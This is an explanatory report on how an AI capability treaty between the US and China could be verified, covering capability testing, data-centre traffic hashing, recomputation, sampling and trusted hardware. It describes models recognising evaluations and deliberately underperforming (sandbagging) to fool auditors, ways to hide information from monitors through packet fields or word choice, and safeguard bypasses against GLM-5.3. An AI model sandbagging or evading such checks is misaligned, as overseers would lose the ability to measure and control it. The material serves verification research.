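Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. These models date from early 2025, and there is no obvious reason why stronger ones would be worse at this. A model needs this ability to behave differently only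 when it is being tested, though having the ability doesn't mean it will do so.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify them. Studying the models' answers failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the numbers inside the models was more promising but produced false alarms. Better prompts did not reliably restore the missing ability, but further training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task.

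This is the most useful result for a treaty, and one of its drawbacks matters less there than in the study. Training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An inspector checking a limit does not need to prove intent, because the rule concerns what the model can do after a reasonable amount of training. A more serious drawback is that the researchers prepared these models themselves. A government trying to defeat an inspection would have more time and money, and nobody has shown that one demonstration would be enough in that case.

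The lack of a reliable detector also affects ordinary buyers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The concern is reasonable, and it applies equally to an American model under Chinese inspection.

### Training, repetition and a margin

In the strongest available protocol, testers would try to train the model to do the forbidden task, or a harmless stand-in for it, before testing it. They need the model's weights for this, or at least a way to train the model where it is hosted. With the weights, they can also examine the model's internals and run it as often as they like. If they can only send questions through the developer's service, they can test the model only as the developer chooses to present it.

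They would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer trains the model further, and periodically even if the model hasn't changed, because elicitation methods improve. A result should include a date and describe the effort behind it, as in "below 20% after four weeks of training by 12 people", so that a later team can try to overturn it.

A safety margin can cover part of the remaining gap between the testers' best effort and somebody else's. Suppose experience shows that a determined owner can double a score, as Z.ai did. To keep the later score under 20%, the top of the interval in the test must then be under 10%. With 200 tasks, that lowers the number a model can solve and still pass from 30 to 13. The calculation is crude, since scores do not double neatly and the next developer may do better than Z.ai. It still shows the drawback of a safety margin, because the model in the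 example, which solved 30 tasks, would now clearly fail although nobody has seen it do anything forbidden. Developers on both sides would object to this, with some justification.

Governments could reduce the cost of testing by setting two thresholds. A model below the lower threshold passes, a model above the upper one fails, and a model between them gets a longer and more expensive examination.

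### Secret questions

A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model for them. In ordinary benchmarking this can inflate scores, so CAISI keeps some of its tests private. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite programs in a different programming language. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Their scores on a public software test were much closer, at 75.3% and 81.0%. The tests measure different skills, so the contrast doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on public questions. But Z.ai placed its model between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than a version older than both.

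Under a capability limit, a developer that knows the test questions could use them to ensure a low score rather than a high one. The testers therefore have to keep the questions secret from the developer, which is also the organisation that most needs to trust the result. A company whose model is found to exceed the limit will want to know which tasks led to that result and whether they were fair.

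A second reason to keep tests secret is that some cover dangerous subjects. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs difficult questions and an answer key, and the key would be useful to the people the limit is meant to stop. Neither government would want to give it to the other. CAISI's biology test avoids part of this problem by measuring whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers are right. This is safer to run, but it measures the model's willingness to answer more than the knowledge a capability limit is meant to restrict.

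As a partial remedy, the two sides could jointly write a large bank of harmless stand-in tasks and draw 200 at random after the developer has handed over a hash of the weights, so that the developer can't adjust the model to the tasks drawn. Each side could also add secret tasks of its own and give the other a hash of them beforehand. In a dispute, a trusted examiner could open the file and confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the score. Both remedies still need a place to run the secret questions on the secret weights, and building one that neither side can use to spy on the other is a separate engineering problem.

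### Testing without the developer's consent

Half of that problem disappears for open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website without needing permission and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions, detect the test from its own traffic or swap in a different model.

Z.ai published the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, at the end of August 2026, so anyone with enough chips can test it. CAISI reported on its hacking ability on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model in that field. On 29 September, Anthropic published Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which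 is a reason to want a second opinion. Irregular and the Japanese institute published results within the next five weeks.

Outsiders can't check closed models this way. They can pay to use one through the developer's service, but the safeguards stay on, the weights stay hidden, and the developer can read every question. CAISI tests American models with the safeguards off only because the companies let it. The British and American institutes, for example, tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had released the weights, and could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark, so the estimate had a larger margin of error than those for the other models.

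The best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed, so the United States can already test much of what Chinese companies release, but China can't do the same with American models. An agreement on mutual testing would therefore give China more new access than it would give the United States. The United States would still gain something, because outsiders can download only what a company chooses to publish. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before outsiders could download it. Testing downloaded weights also doesn't show which model the company's own data centre is running.

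### Who would run the tests

CAISI is the obvious American candidate to do this testing. It has tested Chinese models since 2025, and its findings appear in its reports and NIST's announcements. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers CAISI's findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Chinese model | Date of test or report | CAISI's main finding |
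|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind the best American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, a modest step beyond DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the American leaders |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to a US model of December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Well below the American leaders at hacking |
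| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

Nearly all of these findings compare models with one another. "Eight months behind" helps a government see who is winning, but it can't serve as a treaty limit because the best American models keep improving. CAISI has a tool that could be adapted. It combines many tests into one scale on which every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task would have a 64% chance if it were 400 points higher. A limit at a fixed point on such a scale could remain in use after any single test was dropped, as long as both sides accepted how new tasks were fitted to the scale.

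Beijing would have good reasons to reject CAISI as a judge. CAISI's instructions include assessing the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, and NIST describes it as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. It is also moving closer to the president. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, under a drive to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, which Dinner (2026) describes in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. That month the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Chinese readers have also seen an American proposal that the Commerce Department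 publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. It appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), a translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The translators' introduction treats the report as an argument for holding China back. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so a 72-hour deadline would also leave very little time for elicitation.

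CAISI's access to American models depends on developers' goodwill. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). In August the White House added a voluntary framework under which companies may submit closed models for review before release. The framework expressly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The White House did not plan to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, Washington would have to change it before any Chinese inspector could test an American model under a treaty.

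American methods are also unfinished. Testing a biological limit would require an uplift study, which is a trial with volunteers. CAISI's draft guidance for these studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

China already has a different kind of compulsory review. Under 2023 measures, companies that offer generative AI to the public and could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Carvao stresses that this system is closely tied to censorship. The 2024 technical document for the assessment, TC260-003, sets numerical pass marks, which American reviewers mostly lack. Among other things, at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. But the provider compiles the question bank itself,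 and the questions test whether a model produces content that, for example, violates official values or discriminates. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore still get full marks.

China also has expertise in capability testing outside that process. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of dangerous capabilities. Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai spent two weeks testing and strengthening its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and worked with vetted security partners to do so, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. ChinaTechNews reports that those who tried the model, including Tsinghua University, Nankai University and security firms such as Qi An Xin, found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. People with those skills can run a hacking evaluation, but these testers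 were working with the developer, and an American inspector would want independent ones.

A third country could run the tests instead, and the British and Japanese institutes have shown that they can. But Britain and Japan are American allies, so Beijing might not regard them as neutral. Private firms such as Irregular have the skills but depend on clients. A lighter option would let developers run the tests and give inspectors the power to check them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes a similar arrangement in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, and officials can verify their claims. Inspectors abroad would lack the legal powers that support this arrangement.

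Between rivals, a joint team is probably the most realistic choice. Americans and Chinese would run the same tests on the same weights, and each side could also try its own elicitation methods. They would not need to agree on how capable a model is, because the model would fail if either side got it over the limit and could show the record. The side that wants to find a violation would therefore do the elicitation, which is the best guarantee that somebody will try hard. The drawback is that each country would have to let the other's best engineers spend weeks training its most valuable model.

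## How can an inspector know which model a data centre is running?

The American inspectors hold a hash of the weights that passed the February test, but they can't rely on the company's computers to report what ran in Guizhou in March. Cankaya instead proposes that the inspectors collect hashes of all the traffic leaving the building, later pick some of it at random, and have the work behind it run again with the approved weights. If the second run gives the same answer, the approved model almost certainly produced the original.

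### One request, from the user to the verdict

A user asks the company's chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches a group of servers whose only link to the outside passes through a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap cuts the whole stream of data, including file transfers and other people's conversations, into blocks and calculates a hash of each one. It can't identify which data are requests.

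The hashes travel to the inspectors over an optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre, which at its simplest is two strands of glass fused together, gives the company a copy of the signal. The company calculates the hashes itself and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The hashes then serve as a *commitment*, because the company can't alter its record of the traffic without the inspectors being able to detect it.

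The company keeps the traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each run of hashes represents. An entry might record hashes 5,001 to 5,040 as the answer to request 812, produced by model A on a certain type of chip. The inspectors give the company's claims no weight until they have checked them.

Some weeks later the inspectors happen to pick hashes 5,001 to 5,040. The company has to put the original traffic, the manifest entry, the weights and the technical settings into an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers on its own site. Each side has computers there that it trusts. These computers hash the traffic, compare the result with the commitment, and check that the weights are on the approved list. Next they run the request through the weights again and compare the new answer with the recorded one, a step called *recomputation*. Finally they screen the conversation for forbidden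 uses. If the computers' results match, they release a short verdict.

A check can fail at different points, and the failures mean different things:

- **The company can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash.** The company has failed the check outright, since keeping that data was its responsibility.
- **The new answer differs from the recorded one.** The company may have used another model. It may also have logged a setting wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the inspectors need to investigate before they accuse anyone.
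- **The two sides' computers disagree.** No verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement itself needs an explanation.

Faults complicate inspections because a cheat can blame a suspicious result on one. If inspectors accept that excuse too readily, the checks won't deter anyone, but the agreement won't last long if they treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces, but leaves governments to set the rules for an investigation.

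### The gateway at the edge of the building

All of this depends on the taps covering all the data that leaves the data centre. In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues released a design for a device that could do this, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

Hashing fixes the content of the traffic, but a cheat can hide messages in details that nobody would think to recompute. Every packet of data has a header, and the sender can freely choose some of the numbers in it. For example, when a data centre opens a connection to the outside, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits of secret information. The exact timing of packets can carry more.

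The proposed gateway therefore includes an *active warden*, which overwrites the free fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever supplied the random numbers could hide messages in them too, so each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the warden combines the two. Both sides can watch the output through splitters, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

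The design assumes that guards and sensors make the gateway the only way for data to leave the building, and that the traffic is mostly chatbot answers to outside customers. It also assumes that the company stores everything the gateway hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this storage for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper, a year's record takes up about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

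Hashing those wrappers can fail to keep conversations private if each hash covers too few tokens. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token, and the wrapper held nothing else unpredictable, the inspectors could hash every possible token in advance and use the results to read every conversation. Hashing ten or more tokens together removes the problem.

No one had built the gateway in hardware when the paper appeared. The researchers simulated it in the programming language Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The gateway's components are more mature. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of taps to record trading traffic, and other researchers have built wardens that work at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya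 and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

The largest leak they could not close is in the answers themselves. If recomputation tolerates small differences, the company can hide information in its choice of words, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working flat out, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

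enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with the cheat controlling every answer. For comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Radio signals and power lines offer other routes, and Cankaya thinks that keeping these below about a thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that speed the same model would take some 250 years to leave.

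The gateway also doesn't stop anyone from running a secret job. It makes the results hard to get out, which works well if the result is a large file and badly if it is a password or a yes-or-no answer.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Inspectors can close the leak in the answers only if a second run matches the first exactly. In practice the two runs often differ, even when nobody has cheated.

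The reason is rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

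A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a tiny difference that changes one close choice can change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave one large model the same input 1,000 times, with the usual randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

### Accepting near misses

DiFR ("divergence from reference") is a method for telling this kind of noise from a real change of model or settings. A model gives every possible next token a score. To vary its answers, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates these random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*. If the company records its seeds, the inspectors can generate the same random numbers again, and more than 98% of the tokens then match exactly.

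For the others, the inspectors measure how near the miss was:

d = (total for the token they would have picked) − (total for the token on record).

Suppose their totals are 12.40 for "contract" and 12.38 for "agreement", and the company's answer has "agreement". Then d is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious. Because one token is weak evidence, the inspectors average d over many tokens and compare the average with the range they get from machines known to be running the correct model.

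Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models by deliberately running them with the wrong settings. The table gives results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection, with false alarms held below 1%.

| Tokens checked | Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Working memory stored in 8 bits | Slightly too much randomness |
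|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The poor results in the last column matter little for a treaty, because a model with slightly more randomness is still the same model. The method missed the added randomness when the inspectors accepted results from several types of chip as honest, which widened the range of normal noise. When both sides used the same type of chip and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

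More importantly, none of the tests replaced the model with a retrained version of itself. Most replacements should be easier to catch than a compressed copy of the right model, but a version retrained to behave differently only on certain requests might match the original on almost all others, and a random sample might not include those requests.

False alarms would also add up. At a rate of 1%, inspectors who make 300 checks a day would get about three false alarms daily. They would probably have to reduce that number by checking longer stretches of text each time.

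Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that serve Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to the public, using about half a million tokens from each. Two companies' results were consistent with the model they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of those were using an outdated prompt template, which probably accounted for much of the difference. An inspector who treated divergence as proof of cheating could have wrongly accused those two companies.

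The method requires almost nothing of the company beyond recording its seeds. The inspectors need the model's weights. They can feed in a finished answer all at once instead of generating it one token at a time, which typically lets a chip process three to five times as many tokens in the same time. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check.

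A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed samples of the numbers inside the model. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, and on matching chips it adds less than half a byte of data per token. However, a company could generate text with another model, run that text through the approved model, and record the resulting numbers. Those samples would pass the comparison, so inspectors would still need the check on tokens.

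### Removing the differences

Any tolerance for noise gives a cheat some room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors rarely need to allow any, because most of the noise is predictable. The company would have to log five things:

1. the type of chip;
2. the exact weights;
3. how it divided the work among chips;
4. the versions of its software;
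5. how many requests the chips were processing together at each step.

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number to the log per step. With all five fixed, repeated runs on the same type of chip gave results that were identical to the last bit. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so that inspectors wouldn't need the same chips. The program exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for the most complicated part of the model.

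That model, Qwen3-4B, is small, and the program doesn't yet cover the design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. A Chinese data centre with domestic chips would need a new version of the program. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the one real exception among the models tested. It gave varying results even under fixed conditions, because part of its software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. An agreement could forbid such software, since alternatives exist.

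Exact matching makes the check pass or fail, and it takes little computation if the inspectors check only a sample. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 conversations a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would occupy about three server processors. Imitating the rounding would multiply that by ten or more, so 30 processors is a safer estimate.

A different solution is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps and uses it to settle disputes. Suppose the company and the inspectors run the same training job and end up with different weights. Both give a referee hashes of the states they saved during training, and the referee finds the first interval in which the hashes differ. Both sides repeat that interval with more frequent hashes until they have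 narrowed the dispute to one training step, and then to one operation within it, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee then does that operation to see who was wrong.

If at least one side is honest, the referee always ends up with the correct result, so there is no error rate to argue about. Finding the disputed step is also fairly cheap. With 20 saved states at each level, the two sides repeat less than 6% of the job. But somebody has to run the whole job twice in the first place, and the fixed order slows every run. On Nvidia's A100 chip, Arun and colleagues measured these costs:

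| Model | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 126% (light further training only) |

No company would accept a slowdown of that size for all its work. RepOps also worked on only one chip at a time and only with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than those most developers now use. For everyday inference, logging the five facts looks like the better choice, and Verde's way of narrowing down a dispute could help when the two sides' computers produce different results.

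### How many checks are enough?

Let p be the share of the work that breaks the rule, and n the number of random checks. The chance that every check misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n checks come back clean, the inspectors can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly

p = 3 / n.

If 300 checks find no violations, an inspector can put an upper limit of 1% on the violation rate. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so a few dozen processors can check an enormous one.

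A small percentage of an enormous building can still be a lot, though. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. One per cent of that is 170 million requests. Now suppose only one request in a million is forbidden, which is 17,000 a day. Inspectors who make 300 checks a day make 109,500 in a year, and their chance of finding even one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10.

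The company could answer some six million forbidden requests and have a 90% chance of getting through the year unnoticed.

The inspectors would need about 8,200 checks a day to raise the chance of detection to 95%. Based on the figure above, that would take around 80 processors, which is affordable. No realistic number of checks would find a single group that uses the model for one week to plan an attack.

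Sampling works much better against large, steady cheating. If a company with 100,000 chips diverted 1% of them to secret training, those 1,000 chips could reach the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, in about a month. If the diverted work made up 1% of the records, an inspector who checked 300 random records on the first day would have a 95% chance of finding it.

The formula assumes that inspectors sample from a complete record and that each check recognises any violation it covers. If checks recognise only half of the violations, 300 clean checks put the upper bound on the violation rate at 2%, not 1%. Inspectors should also sample by the amount of computing, not the number of requests, since otherwise a few large jobs could be missed among millions of small ones.

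A low chance of detection may still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Under a principle Cankaya borrows from cryptography, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must be greater than the gain from cheating. With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than ten times the expected gain. It's hard to think of a penalty that large when the gain is a lead in AI that a government considers decisive.

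### Why training is harder to check

An answer to a user is easier for an inspector to check than training, because it is short, leaves the data centre soon after the request arrives, and takes little computation to repeat.

For inference, inspectors can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips and tap the modest traffic that crosses it. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with one another and send very little outside, so Cankaya expects that the boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster, or that the taps will have to sample the much faster internal connections. Training spread over several sites raises further problems.

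Repeating training also takes a lot of computation. Developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the model's state, at intervals during a run. Inspectors can check a stretch of training by repeating it from one checkpoint and seeing whether they arrive at the next. The run in the earlier example uses 10,000 H100 chips for 79 days. If the company saves 100 checkpoints, each stretch lasts 19 hours, and inspectors with 100 chips would need 79 days to repeat one.

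With 1,000 checkpoints, inspectors could repeat the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next in about eight days. Each checkpoint would take up around 3.6 terabytes, so storage would not be an obstacle. But repeating ten stretches would occupy the inspectors' chips for as long as the original run lasted. If the company had slipped forbidden training into 1% of the run, those ten checks would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. This is a serious gap, because a little further training can add a new skill.

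Exact repetition is also less certain for training. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Fixed-order versions exist, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. Verde handles training, but so far only on one chip at a time.

### Power and memory as further evidence

A secret job that sends no data out leaves no traffic to sample. To find it, inspectors have to examine the chips and check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did.

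Electricity use is one clue, since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. Inspectors could install their own meter on the supply line to get a rough measure of how hard the chips were working. If the manifest accounted for 60% of the data centre's capacity but the meter readings suggested 90% was in use, the company would have to explain the difference.

Power readings can also suggest what kind of work chips are doing. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which two researchers, Hausenloy and Li, used Anthropic's Claude to judge whether chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was, from readings of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. Cankaya gives no accuracy figure for these judgements.

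Power measurements can help to show how much computing took place, but they can't show which model did it. A retrained copy of an approved model would draw the same power as the original, because it does the same number of operations. Normal swings in demand could probably also hide the 1,000 diverted chips in the example above, which would draw about 0.7 megawatts out of 70.

A *memory challenge* addresses that question more directly. The inspectors ask a server for a randomly chosen piece of the data it is supposed to hold, such as part of the approved weights, and time the reply. A server can read its own working memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds. Even a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3,000, and fetching the data from another server adds 1,000 to 2,000. In a well-tuned set-up, timing noise is between tens and the low hundreds of nanoseconds, so inspectors should be able to detect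 the delay if the data is held elsewhere.

Those figures come from measurements of separate components. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Inspectors can also use challenges to show that a server holds nothing else. They fill all its memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then ask for pieces of that data. If the replies are correct and fast, there is no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives, during which the servers can't do any other work. Amodo has run early experiments with this kind of wipe.

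A company could still keep the approved weights in memory and answer every challenge correctly while running a second model stored alongside them. The inspectors would have to account for the rest of the memory, or recompute answers to detect any that came from the second model.

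## How can each side check the other without exposing secrets or trusting its chips?

To recompute a conversation in Guizhou, someone has to load the company's model weights, its most valuable file, and a customer's private messages onto a computer. The American inspectors have little reason to believe the result if the Chinese company supplies that computer. But if the inspectors supply it, the company has to expose its weights, and perhaps the work of military customers, to a machine built by a rival.

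Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the government being checked (the prover) works with all its companies to break the agreement undetected, and the government checking it (the verifier) works with all its companies to steal weights, code and training data. The inspectors must also keep their test questions secret.

The two sides can't tolerate the same amount of leakage. A few hundred bits a second is far too slow to smuggle a model out of a data centre, but Cankaya thinks even a handful of leaked bits could matter in a room where the inspectors' computer can read everything.

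### Chips that sign a statement about their software

Many recent processors contain a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. A TEE can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about the software inside it. In outline:

1. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
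2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The inspector checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer.

*PAL*M* (2026) applies this to AI models by pairing Intel's TEE with Nvidia's H100, which measures and signs its own firmware and settings. Under a treaty, the company could load its weights into such a system and the inspectors could load their test. The chips would then sign the score and a hash of the weights. If the data centre also ran its models inside TEEs, inspectors could check that the hash of the running model matched the hash of the tested one. Scher and Thiergart call this nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. When they wrote, the H100's TEE worked on only one chip at a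 time, which is too few for the largest models.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. If the chips in Guizhou are American, the Chinese company has to trust an American firm's hardware with its weights. If they are Chinese, the American inspectors have to accept a signature that depends on a Chinese firm's keys. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation generally moves trust to the vendor's root keys and firmware. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own.

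The security of a TEE also depends on who physically controls the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, assumes that the host will not physically attack the running hardware. It also warns that "attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks that extract secrets from TEEs through physical access to a machine's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded sites, such as cloud data centres, resist such attacks better. That helps a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but in Guizhou the company guarding the building is the one under suspicion, and if it extracted a signing key, it could sign any statement it liked.

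### Adding the missing features to new chips

Some researchers would rather build checks into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposal known as flexHEG, in a three-part study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, which would check how the chip is used and could block work that breaks an agreed rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both features built into new chips and parts retrofitted to old ones, including a version that would repurpose the network controller.

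In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described flexHEG as a proposal. Its full features would mostly go into new chips, so older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. It would also need the cooperation of Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Related work has continued on separate components. Cankaya and colleagues cite tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips and a 2025 design for a memory component that monitors a chip's traffic. Of the twenty hardware mechanisms that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses, the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters and enforcement built into the hardware, are the least mature.

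FlexHEG's designers want the design to be open so that both countries can look for back doors. This would help them find design flaws, but it wouldn't show that the factory had built the chip as designed. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the trace chemicals in its silicon, a change nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 Oxford study that concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and that nobody can patch such flaws once the chip is in use.

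### Thirty years of nuclear information barriers

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first. They can identify a warhead by the radiation it gives off, but a full measurement would also reveal how it is built. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on *information barriers*, devices that take the measurement and show only pass or fail. The host has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged it.

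According to Cankaya, three decades of effort to build electronics that both sides could trust failed for anything more complex than extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Papers from the field itself are broadly consistent with that. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* uses old hardware because its makers could hardly have sabotaged it with a future inspection in mind. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that someone can tamper with hardware below the level of a single transistor, and propose passive sensors instead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*,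 measured without electronics, using neutrons and detectors made of a bubble-forming emulsion. They confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Even so, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reports that decades of research have not produced a fully worked-out protocol.

AI inspectors can't avoid electronics, because running a model takes a great deal of computing. Cankaya proposes that each country trust only its own chips, so the two don't need to find one they both trust. Both would inspect a few parts too simple to hide anything, such as fibre splitters.

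### A sealed room with three computers

The auditing environment in Guizhou would contain at least three small groups of computers. The Chinese side would trust one, the American side another, and a third party the last. They would come from different suppliers and run different software, so that no single flaw would affect them all. The equipment could fit in as few as three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

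The inspectors use a one-way optical link to send in the hashes they want to check. The link has a laser only at their end and a detector only at the other. An isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards, and the company can watch the fibre through splitters to confirm that nothing comes out. The company then supplies the records behind those hashes, and splitters copy the records to all three groups.

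Each group repeats the work. A small, carefully built computer can't run a large model, so Cankaya pairs it with fast commercial chips that nobody needs to trust. The small computer gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, because a sabotaged chip could simply return it. Without that answer, the chip can match the record only by doing the calculation.

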